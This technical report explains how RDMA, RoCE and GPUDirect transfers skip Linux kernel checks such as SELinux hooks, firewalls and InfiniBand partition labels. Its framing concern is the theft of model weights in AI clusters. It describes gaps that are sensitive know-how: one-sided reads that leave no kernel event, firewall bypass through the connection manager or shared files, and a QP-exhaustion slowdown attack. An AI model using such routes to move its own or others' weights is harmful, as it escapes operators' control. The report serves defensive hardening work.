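# How RDMA, GPUDirect and accelerator links bypass operating system access control

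## What the operating system checks and what RDMA skips

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware on behalf of every program. To open a file or send data over a network, a program makes a system call, a request that the kernel carries out or refuses. Access control on Linux depends on programs going through the kernel in this way.

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets network cards copy data straight from one machine's memory into another's without either machine's kernel handling the data. It began in supercomputing, and data centres adopted it because it is fast and leaves the processors free for other work. *RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that RDMA accounts for up to 70% of network traffic in the cloud. *JANUS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on access rules for RDMA, lists training large language models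 among RDMA's uses. The data in that case are tensors, arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights or the intermediate results of computing with them. Model weights can be worth stealing, so it matters which checks remain when the kernel no longer does the copying.

### Labels, rules and hooks

Ordinary Linux permissions are discretionary, meaning the owner of a file decides who may read it. Under mandatory access control (MAC), an administrator instead sets one policy for the whole system, which users and their programs cannot change. *Labeled IPsec Traffic Selector Support for the Internet Key Exchange Protocol* (Wouters and Prasad, October 2023), an internet standard, gives the usual definition, in which every subject (such as a process) and every object (such as a file) has a security label, and the policy's rules grant or refuse access based on those labels.

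SELinux, which the US National Security Agency presented to Linux developers in 2001, is a MAC system of this kind. Its labels are strings such as `system_u:object_r:printer_port_t`, in which the colons separate an identity, a role and a type. Most rules concern the type. Linux Journal's *Networking in NSA Security-Enhanced Linux* gives this example:

```
allow lpd_t printer_port_t:tcp_socket name_bind;
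```

Here `lpd_t` is the type of the print server's process, and `printer_port_t` is the type that the policy assigns to TCP port 515, the standard printer port. The rule lets the print server bind a TCP socket it created to that port so that it can accept connections there. Every such rule specifies a source type, a target type, a class of object and a permission, according to a textbook chapter from Pearson. SELinux refuses any request that no rule allows, even one from root, the account that can do anything on a standard Linux system.

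These checks limit the damage from a break-in. Red Hat's *Security-Enhanced Linux* gives the example of an attacker who takes over an Apache web server but cannot use that process to read users' home directories unless a rule permits it. *InfiniBand SELinux Support* (Jurgens, 2016), slides from the network-card maker Mellanox, describes one machine with two copies of the same web server, "top-secret" and "standard". Each copy can serve only its own directories and talk only to its own peers, through its own ports and network interfaces.

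These controls work only if the kernel checks the policy at the right moments. *Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, describes the framework for these checks, which entered the mainstream kernel in December 2003. The framework adds fields for labels to the kernel's records of processes, files, sockets and other objects. It also adds LSM hooks, which are points in the kernel's code where it calls a security module such as SELinux to allow or deny an operation. One hook, `security_inode_permission()`, runs when a process tries to access an inode, the kernel's record of a file. If SELinux denies access, the system call fails. SELinux can check an operation this way only when the kernel runs the code that contains the hook.

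Complete mediation is the principle that every access to a protected object must be checked against current authority. This is demanding because a system that saves the result of a check must update it whenever someone's authority changes. Linux comes fairly close for files. An SELinux hook runs when a process opens a file and again at each read or write call, and SELinux repeats the full check if the policy or labels have changed since the file was opened.

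Even on a single machine, the operating system doesn't check every access. A program can map a file into its memory and then read it with ordinary processor instructions. A hook runs when the program maps the file, but not when it later reads it. The program is still limited by the page table, a record in memory of which addresses it may reach. The kernel writes the page table and the processor enforces it. RDMA extends this compromise across a network, with the network card enforcing the limits instead of the processor.

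The operating system labels files, processes, sockets and similar objects, but not the data in them. Suppose an administrator gives a file of model weights the type `weights_t` and permits only processes of type `trainer_t` to read it. Once a training process has read the file, the weights are in its memory with no record of where they came from. If the process writes them to a new file, the policy's rules for new files determine that file's label, regardless of its contents.

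After the read, only the process's own label limits where the contents go. The administrator can tighten that limit by letting `trainer_t` write to very few files and connect to very few ports. This works well as long as the process has to make a system call to get data out, because the hooks are in the system call path.

### Firewalls and labelled networking

A host firewall is a second set of checks in the same kernel. Linux's packet filter, which administrators configure with tools such as `iptables`, compares packets with rules about addresses, ports and protocols, and drops those the rules forbid. Rules of this kind do not distinguish a `trainer_t` process from any other process on the machine.

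SELinux can fill some of that gap. According to *Improve network_support.md* (Miettinen, 2020), a proposed revision of the SELinux project's handbook, SELinux applies network controls at two places in the kernel. It checks system calls such as `bind` at the socket interface, and it checks packets in the packet-processing code whenever the machine receives, forwards or sends one. The packet checks are off by default until an administrator enables them in the policy or loads rules for SECMARK, which lets the firewall label packets inside the kernel. SECMARK labels never leave the host (Gentoo Wiki).

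To carry a label from one machine to another takes labelled networking, and on ordinary connections Linux has two main ways to do it.

The older method, the Commercial IP Security Option (CIPSO), puts the label in an optional field of each packet's IP header. Linux added it in kernel 2.6.19, according to *Netlabel* (Edge, 2006). Between machines, CIPSO carries only the label's sensitivity level and categories, so a receiving machine can learn the sending process's sensitivity level but not that its type was `trainer_t`. CALIPSO does the same for IPv6.

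*Introduction to Labeled Networking on Linux* (Moore, 2008) explains that labelled IPsec carries the full SELinux label. It also encrypts and authenticates the packets. Before two machines exchange traffic over IPsec, they negotiate a security association, a shared set of keys and settings. Labelled IPsec includes the label in those settings, so the receiving kernel can infer a packet's label from its association, and individual packets need no label field. Wouters and Prasad standardised the negotiation. The machine that starts it offers one or more labels along with a range of addresses, and the other machine must pick exactly one label, with no wildcards. They also warn that a packet with the wrong label fails to match the IPsec rule and may go out unencrypted if no other rule catches it.

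Both methods depend on the kernel at each end. The sending kernel reads the sending socket's label and either attaches it or chooses the association that represents it. The receiving kernel recovers the label and compares it with the receiving socket's label.

### The parts of an RDMA connection

RDMA runs mainly over InfiniBand or Ethernet. InfiniBand is a dedicated network with its own cards and switches. RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE) runs InfiniBand's transport protocol over Ethernet, and its second version, RoCEv2, wraps each message in standard IP and UDP headers. On either network, a machine needs an RNIC, a network card that can do RDMA.

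An RDMA connection has a queue pair (QP) at each end, consisting of a send queue and a receive queue. A program registers a block of its memory with the RNIC as a memory region and specifies which operations it permits there, such as remote reading or writing. Registration produces an rkey, a 32-bit number that a remote machine must present to access the region.

InfiniBand adds partitions, which divide one physical network into several virtual ones. Each packet carries a partition key (PKey). *SELinux support for Infiniband RDMA* (Jurgens, 2016), a set of proposed kernel patches, describes the PKey as a 16-bit number that identifies the partition, so it is not a cryptographic key. A program called the subnet manager decides which partitions each port belongs to, and the hardware keeps the partitions separate.

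RDMA transfers can be two-sided or one-sided. In a two-sided transfer, one program sends data into a buffer that the other program has posted to receive it. In a one-sided transfer, which is either a read or a write, one program names an address in the other machine's memory, and the two RNICs move the data without involving the other machine's program or processor. RDMA also has atomic operations, which read and change a single remote value in one step.

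RDMA has a control path and a data path. The control path covers opening the device, registering memory, and creating, connecting and destroying QPs. According to *Userspace verbs access* in the Linux kernel documentation, a program does these things by sending commands to the kernel through a device file, such as `/dev/infiniband/uverbs0`. The kernel tracks which objects belong to which program, stops one program from touching another's, and cleans up when a program exits. It also pins registered memory, keeping it at a fixed physical address so the RNIC can find it, and limits how much an unprivileged program may pin.

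The data path covers the transfers. During setup, the kernel maps some of the RNIC's control registers into the program's address space. The program can then start a transfer by writing directly to those registers, without a system call. Packt's *Securing high-speed InfiniBand networks*, part of a handbook on SELinux, concludes that the kernel no longer takes an active part in moving data across an InfiniBand link.

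### One gigabyte over TCP

Suppose a process on machine A holds a 1 GB tensor in memory and a process on machine B needs it. Both machines run a host firewall and SELinux with its packet checks switched on. A transfer over TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic, goes as follows.

| Step | System call | LSM hook | Firewall rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's process opens a port and waits | Yes (`socket`, `bind`, `listen`, `accept`) | Yes: may this process use this port? | No |
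| A's process connects | Yes (`socket`, `connect`) | Yes: may this process connect to this port? | Yes, on the packets that open the connection |
| A's process hands over the tensor | Yes, once per chunk | Yes, at every call | No |
| A's kernel sends the packets | No | Yes, up to three packet checks | Yes, outgoing rules |
| B's kernel receives the packets | No | Yes, up to four packet checks | Yes, incoming rules |
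| B's process collects the tensor | Yes, once per chunk | Yes, at every call | No |

Moore describes SELinux's packet checks. For an outgoing packet, SELinux checks whether the socket may send traffic with the packet's SECMARK label, and whether traffic with the sender's label may leave through the network interface and go to the destination address. For an incoming packet, it makes equivalent checks on the interface and source address, then checks the receiving socket against the sender's label and the SECMARK label.

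The kernel repeats these checks throughout the transfer. If the program on A sends the tensor in chunks of 1 MB, it makes 1,000 system calls, and a hook runs on each one. On standard Ethernet the tensor fills roughly 690,000 frames. The kernel usually processes packets in larger blocks, which the network card splits into frames, so it performs fewer packet checks than that, but still many thousands. An administrator who tightens the policy halfway through the transfer can therefore stop the second half.

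Few AI clusters would run the transfer with all of this enabled, and the packet checks are rare outside specialised systems. But with TCP the administrator can enable it, because every byte passes through kernel code that contains hooks.

### The same gigabyte over RDMA

Now the process on A places the same tensor in B's memory with a one-sided write.

| Step | System call | LSM hook | Firewall rule |
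|---|---|---|---|
| Both processes open the RNIC's device file | Yes | Yes, on the device file | No |
| Both register memory: A the tensor, B an empty 1 GB buffer | Yes | On the device file only | No |
| Both create a QP and prepare it for use | Yes | On the device file; on InfiniBand, SELinux can also check the partition | No |
| They swap QP numbers, and B sends its buffer's address and rkey | Yes, if they use an ordinary socket | Yes, as for any TCP connection | Yes, as for any TCP connection |
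| A's process posts a write of 1 GB | No | No | No |
| A's RNIC reads the tensor from memory and sends it | No | No | No |
| B's RNIC checks the packets and writes the data to memory | No | No | No |
| A's process polls its memory until the RNIC reports completion | No | No | No |

The kernel takes part in every step through the fourth row, and a strict policy could stop the exchange at several points. From the fifth row on, neither kernel can refuse it. A single request can cover the whole gigabyte, which the RNIC divides into about 244,000 packets if each holds 4,096 bytes, the largest payload that the protocol allows. The firewall doesn't affect these packets because the RNIC handles them itself. Even if an administrator on B wrote an `iptables` rule to drop everything on UDP port 4791, the port that RoCEv2 uses, the tensor would still arrive. Chen and colleagues make the same point about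 Open vSwitch, a software switch that many clouds use to filter traffic between virtual machines.

The next tensor also skips the checks in the first four rows. A training program sets up its connections when it starts and then reuses them, possibly for weeks. The ratio of checks to data falls towards zero the longer an RDMA connection is used, whereas on TCP it stays roughly constant.

One-sided reads are a particular concern for theft. If B has registered a region that holds model weights and permits remote reading, a process on A with a working QP and the rkey can fetch the weights at any time. B's process makes no call during the read. B's kernel cannot refuse the read and has no event to log.

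The RNIC performs its own checks. Heer and colleagues built an open RoCEv2 card on programmable chips that reads the operation code, QP number and sequence number from each arriving packet. The card compares them with a table that the software filled in when it set up the QP, and drops the packet if the sequence number is not the expected one. A standard RNIC also compares the rkey, the address and the type of operation with the memory region's entry. These checks run at full network speed, but they compare a packet with the record of an earlier decision, much as a page table check does for a memory access, and SELinux is not involved.

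### The fields of a RoCEv2 packet

Whether a device, rather than the kernel, could apply SELinux's rules to RDMA traffic depends on what it could read from the packets. Chen and colleagues describe the format of a packet that begins a read or a write.

| Part of the packet | Contents that matter for access control |
|---|---|
| Ethernet header | Hardware addresses of the sending and receiving ports |
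| IP header | Network addresses of the two machines |
| UDP header | Port numbers |
| Base transport header (BTH) | Destination QP number, operation code, packet sequence number, PKey |
| RDMA extended transport header (RETH) | Address in the target's memory, length of the transfer, rkey |
| Payload | Part of the tensor, if the operation is a write |
| Two checksums (ICRC and FCS) | Protection against accidental corruption, with no secret key |

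When a write spans many packets, only the first carries the RETH, so most of the 244,000 packets in the example have no rkey.

No field in the packet holds an SELinux label. The packet identifies the destination QP but not the process using it, and nothing in it identifies the sending process. The PKey is the closest thing to a label, since SELinux policy can assign a type to it, but it identifies a partition that many processes on many machines may share and doesn't describe the payload.

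CIPSO could not simply fill the gap, because the kernel code that would add its label never runs on a RoCEv2 connection. The label sits in the IP header, which the kernel writes on a TCP connection but the RNIC writes on a RoCEv2 connection. In the design by Heer and colleagues, the card generates the IP and UDP headers after it has assembled the rest of the packet.

A conventional firewall rule would also be too coarse, even on a device that received these packets. Such rules match on the two addresses, the two ports and the protocol. Chen and colleagues give the example of an operator who wants to let a client read a memory region but not write to it. Reads and writes on one connection share all of these values, so a rule that blocks the writes also blocks the reads. To tell them apart, a filter has to examine the operation code in the BTH.

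### The claim in its exact form

Heer and colleagues write that bypassing the operating system means bypassing every security feature and access control in it. This is right about the data path but overstated for RDMA as a whole, since a program cannot get a QP or an rkey without going through the kernel, and the kernel can still end a connection by destroying its QP. Jurgens, who was adding SELinux checks to InfiniBand, argued more carefully in his patches that because RDMA allows programs to bypass the kernel, all enforcement has to happen while the connection is being set up. In his slides, he counts this as an advantage because users keep the normal performance of their network.

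This report tests the claim that the kernel mediates setup but not the transfers that follow, first for RDMA and then for the GPU and accelerator links that move tensors in a similar way.

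## The checks Linux still makes when an RDMA connection is set up

The kernel can refuse any step on the control path. Speed is not critical there, as *Dissecting a Small InfiniBand Application Using the Verbs API* (2011) points out, so the kernel can run checks that would be too slow on every transfer.

### The setup calls in order

The table shows what each call meets on a machine that runs SELinux.

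| Setup call | Ordinary Linux checks | SELinux checks |
|---|---|---|
| Open `/dev/infiniband/uverbs0` | File permissions | May this process open a device file with this label? |
| Register memory | Can the process reach this memory itself? Is it under its limit for pinned memory? | May it send commands to this device file? |
| Create a QP | Is its group of processes under its limit for RDMA objects? | May it send commands to this device file? |
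| Set the QP's port and PKey | Does the port have this PKey? | The same, and on InfiniBand: may it use this partition? |
| Connect to the remote QP | Are the settings valid? | May it send commands to this device file? |

Linux has the most control at the first step, because a process that cannot open the device file normally cannot use the RNIC. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MTRDMA*, a paper on sharing RNICs between customers, that every RDMA control command needs a file descriptor, the handle a process gets by opening such a file. A process can also inherit a descriptor from its parent or receive one from another process, but SELinux checks the label of the process that sends a command, regardless of which process opened the file.

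When a program registers memory, the kernel finds that memory through the program's own page table. A program can therefore register only memory that it can already reach. Administrators set the limit on pinned memory in `/etc/security/limits.conf`, according to Red Hat's *Prerequisites for using Infiniband*. No LSM hook receives the address or contents of the memory, so SELinux treats a buffer of model weights like any other buffer. (GPU memory takes a different route to registration.)

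The kernel makes few checks when a process creates a QP. It requires the `CAP_NET_RAW` privilege for a raw packet QP, which lets a program write its own Ethernet headers. Any process that has reached this stage can create ordinary QPs, up to its limits.

A program must move a new QP through a series of states before the QP can carry traffic. The program first specifies a port and a position in that port's table of PKeys, and later supplies the address and QP number of the remote end. Mellanox's *security.c* (2016), the kernel file that contains SELinux's partition check, runs the check only when a program sets the port, the PKey position or an alternate (backup) path. Supplying the remote QP number does not trigger the check, so SELinux has no rule about which machine or process is at the other end.

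### Why ioctl rules cannot separate RDMA operations

Programs send most RDMA commands with `ioctl`, a system call that passes a numbered command and an argument to a device driver. For each file, SELinux grants or denies a process permission to use `ioctl`. This can be too coarse because, as Google engineer Vander Stoep explained, one driver may offer both harmless commands, such as reading its version number, and dangerous ones, such as writing to physical memory. In 2015 he added SELinux rules that list the individual commands a process may use.

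With rules like these, an administrator might hope to let a process query the RNIC but not register memory for remote reading. For RDMA this doesn't work. In Vander Stoep's code, SELinux looks only at the lowest 16 bits of the command, which hold an 8-bit type and an 8-bit number. Mellanox's *rdma user ioctl cmds* (2018), a kernel header file, defines a single command for all operations on the `uverbs` device, with type 0x1b and number 1. The program writes the operation it wants, such as creating a QP, into a structure in its own memory and passes the structure's address as the argument. SELinux does not read that structure. If the policy gives the device file the type `rdma_device_t`, the finest rule available is:

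```
allowxperm trainer_t rdma_device_t:chr_file ioctl 0x1b01;
```

This rule permits every RDMA operation that a program can request through `ioctl`. Wang and colleagues note that programs can also send commands to the device with `write`. SELinux has only one permission for writing to the file. An administrator can therefore allow or forbid RDMA on the device file, but has almost no way to allow some operations and forbid others.

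### Labels on partitions

SELinux can make more specific checks on InfiniBand, using patches that the kernel's maintainers merged in 2017. Jurgens, who wrote the patches, needed something that the kernel could check once and the hardware would then enforce by itself. He chose partitions because a QP can send and receive only packets that carry its own PKey. If the kernel controls which PKey a QP gets, it also controls which part of the network the QP can reach for as long as the QP exists.

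The patches let an administrator label two new kinds of object. The first is a range of PKey values on a subnet (an InfiniBand network under one subnet manager). A process needs the `access` permission on that label to use those PKeys. This resembles the print server's rule for TCP port 515, except that the label covers a whole partition. The label belongs to the subnet, so the same rule applies no matter which of the machine's RNICs or ports a program uses.

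The other new object is an InfiniBand port on the machine, and its only permission is `manage_subnet`. The subnet manager assigns partitions by sending management packets through a privileged interface on each port. A process that could use this interface might change the partitions and defeat the PKey rules. Unlike ordinary RDMA traffic, management packets pass through the kernel, so the kernel can check each one. To save time, it stores the result of SELinux's subnet management check as a flag and reads the flag for each packet.

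Mellanox's file shows how the PKey check works. When a process creates a QP, the kernel stores the process's label with it. When the process later asks for a port and a PKey position, the kernel looks up the port's subnet and the PKey at that position. It passes these and the stored label to an LSM hook, `security_ib_pkey_access()`. If SELinux refuses, the system call fails before the request reaches the RNIC's driver, and the QP remains unusable. If a QP has several processes attached, every process's label must pass.

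The kernel also keeps a list of the QPs that use each PKey position. When an administrator loads a new policy, or the subnet manager changes a port's PKey table, the kernel repeats the check for each QP on these lists. If a QP fails the check, the kernel puts it into an error state, where it can no longer transfer data, and reports a fatal error to the program.

An administrator can therefore cut off a running RDMA connection by changing the SELinux policy, even though the kernel handles none of the data. Complete mediation requires saved access decisions to be updated when authority changes, and Linux does this for partitions. However, the cutoff stops all traffic on the QP and doesn't affect data that has already arrived.

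### An example with two partitions

Suppose a cluster has one InfiniBand subnet with the prefix `fe80::`. Training jobs use partition 0x8001, and the servers that answer users' requests use partition 0x8002. One machine runs both kinds of work, so its port belongs to both partitions and to the default partition, 0xffff, which InfiniBand networks normally provide. In SELinux, the training processes have the type `trainer_t` and the serving processes have `server_t`. Process types are called domains.

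The `ibpkeycon` statement labels a PKey, and *Infiniband Statements*, part of the documentation for SELinux's policy language CIL, gives its syntax. Without the declarations of the types, the policy is:

```
(ibpkeycon fe80:: 0x8001 (system_u object_r train_pkey_t ((s0) (s0))))
(ibpkeycon fe80:: 0x8002 (system_u object_r serve_pkey_t ((s0) (s0))))
(allow trainer_t train_pkey_t (infiniband_pkey (access)))
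(allow server_t serve_pkey_t (infiniband_pkey (access)))
```

The outcome depends on which PKey a process requests for its QP.

| PKey requested | `trainer_t` | `server_t` |
|---|---|---|
| 0x8001 (training) | Allowed | Refused |
| 0x8002 (serving) | Refused | Allowed |
| 0xffff (default) | Depends on the rule for unlabelled PKeys | Depends on the rule for unlabelled PKeys |

If an attacker takes over a training process, the checks in the first two rows prevent that process from creating a working QP in the serving partition. If the administrator later deletes the first `allow` rule and reloads the policy, the kernel puts the training process's existing QPs in that partition into the error state.

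The last row shows a gap that is easy to miss. SELinux gives the type `unlabeled_t` to every PKey without an `ibpkeycon` statement. If the policy lets both domains use unlabelled PKeys, their processes can communicate over the default partition despite the other rules. To prevent this, the administrator has to label that partition too, or deny both domains access to `unlabeled_t`.

Policies do grant this access to some programs. In November 2017 Jurgens proposed a rule that let NetworkManager, which configures network connections on many Linux systems, use unlabelled PKeys. Moore (2017), in *networkmanager*, agreed that something like it was necessary to avoid breaking ordinary IP traffic over InfiniBand. He added that without any InfiniBand labels in the policy, every check only tests whether a domain may access `unlabeled_t`, which he called not very interesting. He suggested switching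 the checks off on such systems. SELinux therefore provides no separation between partitions if the administrator has enabled it but written no `ibpkeycon` statements.

The top bit of a PKey marks a port as a full or limited member of the partition, so the training partition appears as 0x8001 on some machines and 0x0001 on others. SELinux compares all 16 bits, so the administrator needs a statement for each form in use.

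### Gaps in the partition check

The check does not cover which memory the program will send. In the example, a hijacked training process can still create a QP in the training partition, connect to any process there that accepts the connection, and send it the model weights. SELinux would allow this just as it allows an ordinary exchange of tensors, because both use the same PKey. The rules keep the weights inside the partition only if no machine in it sends them out by another route.

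SELinux also doesn't compare the labels of the two processes, because each machine's kernel checks only its own process against the partition and doesn't receive the other's label. If one machine in the partition runs without SELinux, any process there that can open the device file can use the partition. Labelled IPsec negotiates the label between the two machines, but QPs have no equivalent, so the partition scheme depends on the subnet manager to admit only machines that the administrator trusts.

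A program can avoid the check if its RNIC has a second interface. Dalessandro (2018), in the Intel slides *SELinux Support in HFI1 and PSM2*, noted that the new SELinux support covered only verbs, the standard programming interface for RDMA. Intel preferred its own library, PSM, for its high-speed network cards, and PSM sent some data without going through the kernel or verbs. PSM packets carry a "job key", a number that the kernel chooses and the card checks in hardware. Dalessandro planned to put the position of the PKey in this number so that the card would also enforce SELinux's decision on PSM traffic. This work was still under development when he presented it.

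The largest gap is RoCE. Jurgens's original code applied the check to every RDMA device. This broke iWARP, a form of RDMA that runs over TCP, because the kernel got an error when it queried an iWARP card for a PKey, and programs could no longer prepare their QPs. Later in 2017, Jurgens fixed this in *IB/core* by skipping enforcement on every link type except InfiniBand, which exempted RoCE as well. He wrote that "for now" the only enforcement mechanism available was specific to InfiniBand.

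The restriction is still in the current kernel source. When a program creates a QP, the code in Mellanox's file checks whether any port on the device runs the InfiniBand protocol. If there is none, it stores no label with the QP, so the PKey check never runs. The file doesn't mention RoCE, but the kernel records RoCE and InfiniBand as separate protocols, so a card with only RoCE ports gets no check.

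On a RoCE cluster, the example policy would load without an error but have no effect on any QP, even though RoCEv2 packets carry a PKey field. Many large AI clusters use RoCE, and on those SELinux can control whether a process may use the RNIC but not which part of the network it may reach.

### Control groups and network namespaces

Linux has two other controls over RDMA devices that work on RoCE as well as InfiniBand. Neither uses SELinux labels.

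A control group, or cgroup, is a set of processes whose resource use the kernel counts and limits together. Container systems normally put each container in its own cgroup. The RDMA cgroup limits how many RDMA objects the group may hold on each device. Wang and colleagues explain that it has only two settings. `hca_handle` limits how many times the group may have the device open, and `hca_object` limits the combined number of QPs, memory regions and other objects. A process below its limit can still connect to any QP and register any memory it can reach, because the cgroup limits only the number of objects.

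A network namespace gives a group of processes its own set of network interfaces, addresses and firewall rules. Containers rely on namespaces to keep their networks apart, but in the default shared mode, every namespace on the machine can use every RDMA device. A process in a container with no ordinary network interface can still use the RNIC if it can open the device file.

An administrator can use the `rdma` tool to switch the system to exclusive mode, which assigns each RDMA device to one namespace. The kernel then blocks processes in other namespaces from opening the device. This is stronger than a quota, but it applies to whole devices, so containers need separate devices to be isolated from each other. Many RNICs can present themselves as several virtual ones for this purpose. The kernel checks the namespace when a process opens the device, as it does with file permissions, and does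 not repeat the check for each transfer.

### Exhausting an RNIC's memory

A quota on RDMA objects matters because an RNIC has little memory of its own. Wang and colleagues report about 2 MB on the card they tested, an NVIDIA ConnectX-6. The card keeps records of active QPs and memory regions in this memory and fetches missing records from the host. A program that creates enough QPs can push another program's records out of the card's memory.

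They measured the effect by repeating an attack that Kong and colleagues had devised. A victim program sent 1 MB messages over 4 QPs on a 100 Gbps link and reached 91.5 Gbps. A second program on the same RNIC then opened 100 QPs and sent 512-byte messages on each. The victim's speed fell to 63 Gbps and then to 3.3 Gbps, a loss of 96.4%. The victim slowed because the card had to keep reloading its QP records. Bandwidth was not short, since the whole link was carrying only about 38 Gbps by then. In a later run, the victim fell to 5.0 Gbps. Registering 16,384 small memory regions also slowed a victim, from 90.4 to 21.4 Gbps.

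These figures come from two directly connected servers, and the thresholds will differ on other cards. The attack slows the victim but does not expose its data. It matters for access control because the attacking program only opened a device it had permission to use and created ordinary QPs, which the kernel would normally allow.

Wang and colleagues found that the stock kernel has no hook to authorise the creation of individual RDMA objects. The existing RDMA hooks cover PKey access, subnet management, and label storage. A label hook runs when a program creates a QP on InfiniBand, but its purpose is to store the creator's label, and the kernel skips it on RoCE. A custom security module could inspect the commands that pass through the general `ioctl` hook, but this would require changing the kernel.

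The RDMA cgroup helps, but it is hard to use because it sets a single limit for all types of object combined. With a limit of 20 objects, the attacker could have only eight QPs, and the victim kept about 65 Gbps. That limit is too low for HERD, a key-value store that needs only 2 QPs but 1,000 memory regions. A limit high enough for HERD would also allow the 100-QP attack.

MTRDMA, the system that Wang and colleagues propose, counts QPs and memory regions separately. It adds a check to `libibverbs`, the library through which programs normally issue verbs. Before the library asks the kernel for a new QP, the check returns an error if the program has reached its quota. In the 100-QP test, MTRDMA reduced the victim's loss to 0.08%. It added about 36 microseconds to the roughly 240 that creating a QP takes, and did not change the data path.

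In this design, the check runs inside the program it is meant to restrain, so a hostile program can skip the library and send its own `ioctl` commands to the kernel. Wang and colleagues tried this and created all 20 QPs they requested. To contain such programs, MTRDMA also uses a guard on the device file, an RDMA cgroup limit, and a regular comparison of its own counts with the kernel's. The MTRDMA paper therefore describes it as a resource containment mechanism, "not a security isolation primitive". Research systems such as LITE and MasQ instead put the control path in the kernel or the virtualisation layer, where a program cannot overwrite it.

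### Control through the TCP exchange

Many programs exchange their QP numbers, addresses and rkeys over an ordinary TCP connection, where the host's firewall and SELinux's socket checks still apply. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, works this way. If the firewall or SELinux blocks the TCP connection, these programs normally cannot set up RDMA.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory takes advantage of this on its supercomputers, which many researchers share. *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2016) describes a firewall that filters connections by who owns the processes at each end. When a program opens a connection, Linux's packet filter holds the first packet and passes it to a program called `netid`. `netid` queries a service on each machine to find the user and groups of the process there. It accepts the connection if both processes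 have the same user, or if the connecting user belongs to the listening process's primary group. It also accepts connections to ports below 1024, which only privileged programs can open, and connections that involve users the administrator has exempted. Otherwise it drops the packet.

The packet filter records each accepted connection and lets its later packets through without repeating the check. On a 10 Gbps Ethernet network, Prout and colleagues found that the check had no noticeable effect on the speed of large transfers. Opening many short connections took about 90% longer with up to seven threads, and the slowdown grew steeply beyond that. RDMA programs tend to open few connections and keep them open, so they would mostly avoid this slowdown.

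Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024), in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*, report that the firewall also controls most RDMA traffic on the laboratory's systems, because most RDMA frameworks use TCP for setup. They rejected labelled networking. In their view, MAC systems divide a computer into a few coarse levels or projects and do not scale to thousands of users and groups, and IPsec would lose many of the hardware accelerations that supercomputers depend on. Their firewall needs no changes to users' programs and works on both RoCE and InfiniBand if the connection is set up over TCP.

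It fails when a program uses InfiniBand's own connection manager instead, because that service exchanges the same details in InfiniBand management packets, which do not pass through the packet filter. The laboratory's engineers acknowledge the gap. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, 2024), a slide presentation from November 2024, still listed direct communication through InfiniBand verbs among the few remaining ways for data to leak between users.

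Two cooperating programs can also avoid the firewall without using the connection manager. The kernel accepts a remote QP number and address without checking how the program got them, so one program could write its details to a shared file for the other to read. The firewall is therefore good at preventing accidental connections and at stopping a program from reaching a service that expects a TCP exchange, but an insider working with someone on another machine can bypass it.

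Even when the exchange goes over TCP, the firewall controls only the TCP connection. The QPs do not depend on that connection once the programs have set them up. If an administrator later removes a user from a project group or blocks the port, the RDMA connection stays open until one of the programs closes it or the kernel destroys its QP.

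## Transfers between network cards and GPU memory

The transfers described so far began and ended in main memory, but most tensors in an AI cluster are in GPU memory. Without special support, a program must copy a tensor from the GPU to main memory before the RNIC can send it, and the receiving machine must copy it onto its own GPU. GPUDirect RDMA removes both copies by letting the RNIC read and write GPU memory directly. According to NVIDIA's guide for driver writers, *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA*, the data travel over PCI Express (PCIe), the bus that connects devices inside a machine.

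The kernel finds main memory through the program's page table, but it cannot find GPU memory this way. On most systems, a GPU address does not correspond to any main memory, and a program crashes if it reads from that address with an ordinary processor instruction. The kernel therefore relies on NVIDIA's driver to find the memory and decide whether the program may register it.

### From a weights file to the network

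Suppose again that only processes of type `trainer_t` may read a file of type `weights_t`. A training process loads 1 GB of weights from the file onto a GPU, then sends them to another machine.

| Step | System call | SELinux check |
|---|---|---|
| Open the GPU's device files | Yes | May this process open these device files? |
| Read the weights file into main memory | Yes | May this process read a `weights_t` file? |
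| Allocate GPU memory | Yes | On the GPU's device files only |
| Copy the weights to the GPU | Normally no | No |
| Pin the GPU memory and register it with the RNIC | Yes | On the device files only |
| Post the transfer | No | No |
| The RNIC reads the GPU's memory and sends the data | No | No |

Registering GPU memory also pins it. In the older of the two registration methods, the program passes a GPU address to the usual registration call. The kernel's RDMA code passes the address range to NVIDIA's driver, which pins the memory in 64 KB pages, about 15,300 of them for 1 GB. The driver then exposes those pages through a base address register (BAR), a window of physical addresses that belongs to the GPU on the PCIe bus. It returns their addresses to the RNIC's driver, which loads them into the card.

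From then on, the RNIC reads and writes the GPU's memory just as it does main memory. If the program permitted remote reading, another machine with the rkey can fetch the weights without involving the processor or code running on the GPU.

On older GPUs, the size of the window limited how much memory a program could expose. The smallest window on NVIDIA's Kepler GPUs, from 2012, was 256 MB, of which the driver reserved 32 MB. Current data-centre GPUs generally have a window large enough for all their memory. An administrator can use `nvidia-smi -q` to see how much of the window is in use, but not which data it exposes.

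Pinning can take milliseconds, so NVIDIA advises programs to leave memory pinned after a transfer in case they need it again. Communication libraries often cache registered regions for the same reason. The kernel may therefore have checked a region long before a given transfer. Because training software reuses GPU memory, a buffer that held gradients when the program registered it may hold weights an hour later, and the same rkey will still give access to it.

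### What the kernel can find out at registration

| Information | Available to the kernel? |
|---|---|
| The process and its SELinux label | Yes |
| The range of GPU memory | Yes |
| The RNIC, and whether the process wants to permit remote reading or writing | Yes |
| What the memory contains | No |
| The file the contents came from, and its label | No |
| Which machines will receive the rkey | No |

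The first three rows would be enough for a rule such as "`server_t` may not register GPU memory for remote reading". SELinux has no such rule because no LSM hook receives these details together. A new hook could supply them, but it would help little with training processes, because they have to register GPU memory to exchange gradients and the kernel cannot distinguish a gradient buffer from a copy of the weights. The data lost its link to the `weights_t` file when the process read the file, before the data reached the GPU.

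NVIDIA's driver can withdraw a mapping after registration. The RNIC's driver normally supplies a callback, a function that NVIDIA's driver calls to make the RNIC's driver stop using the memory. NVIDIA lists two triggers for this call, the program freeing the memory and the process exiting early, and a change in SELinux policy is not among them. "Persistent" mappings have no callback. An administrator can still disable the QPs through SELinux's partition rules, but only on InfiniBand.

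### nvidia-peermem and dma-buf

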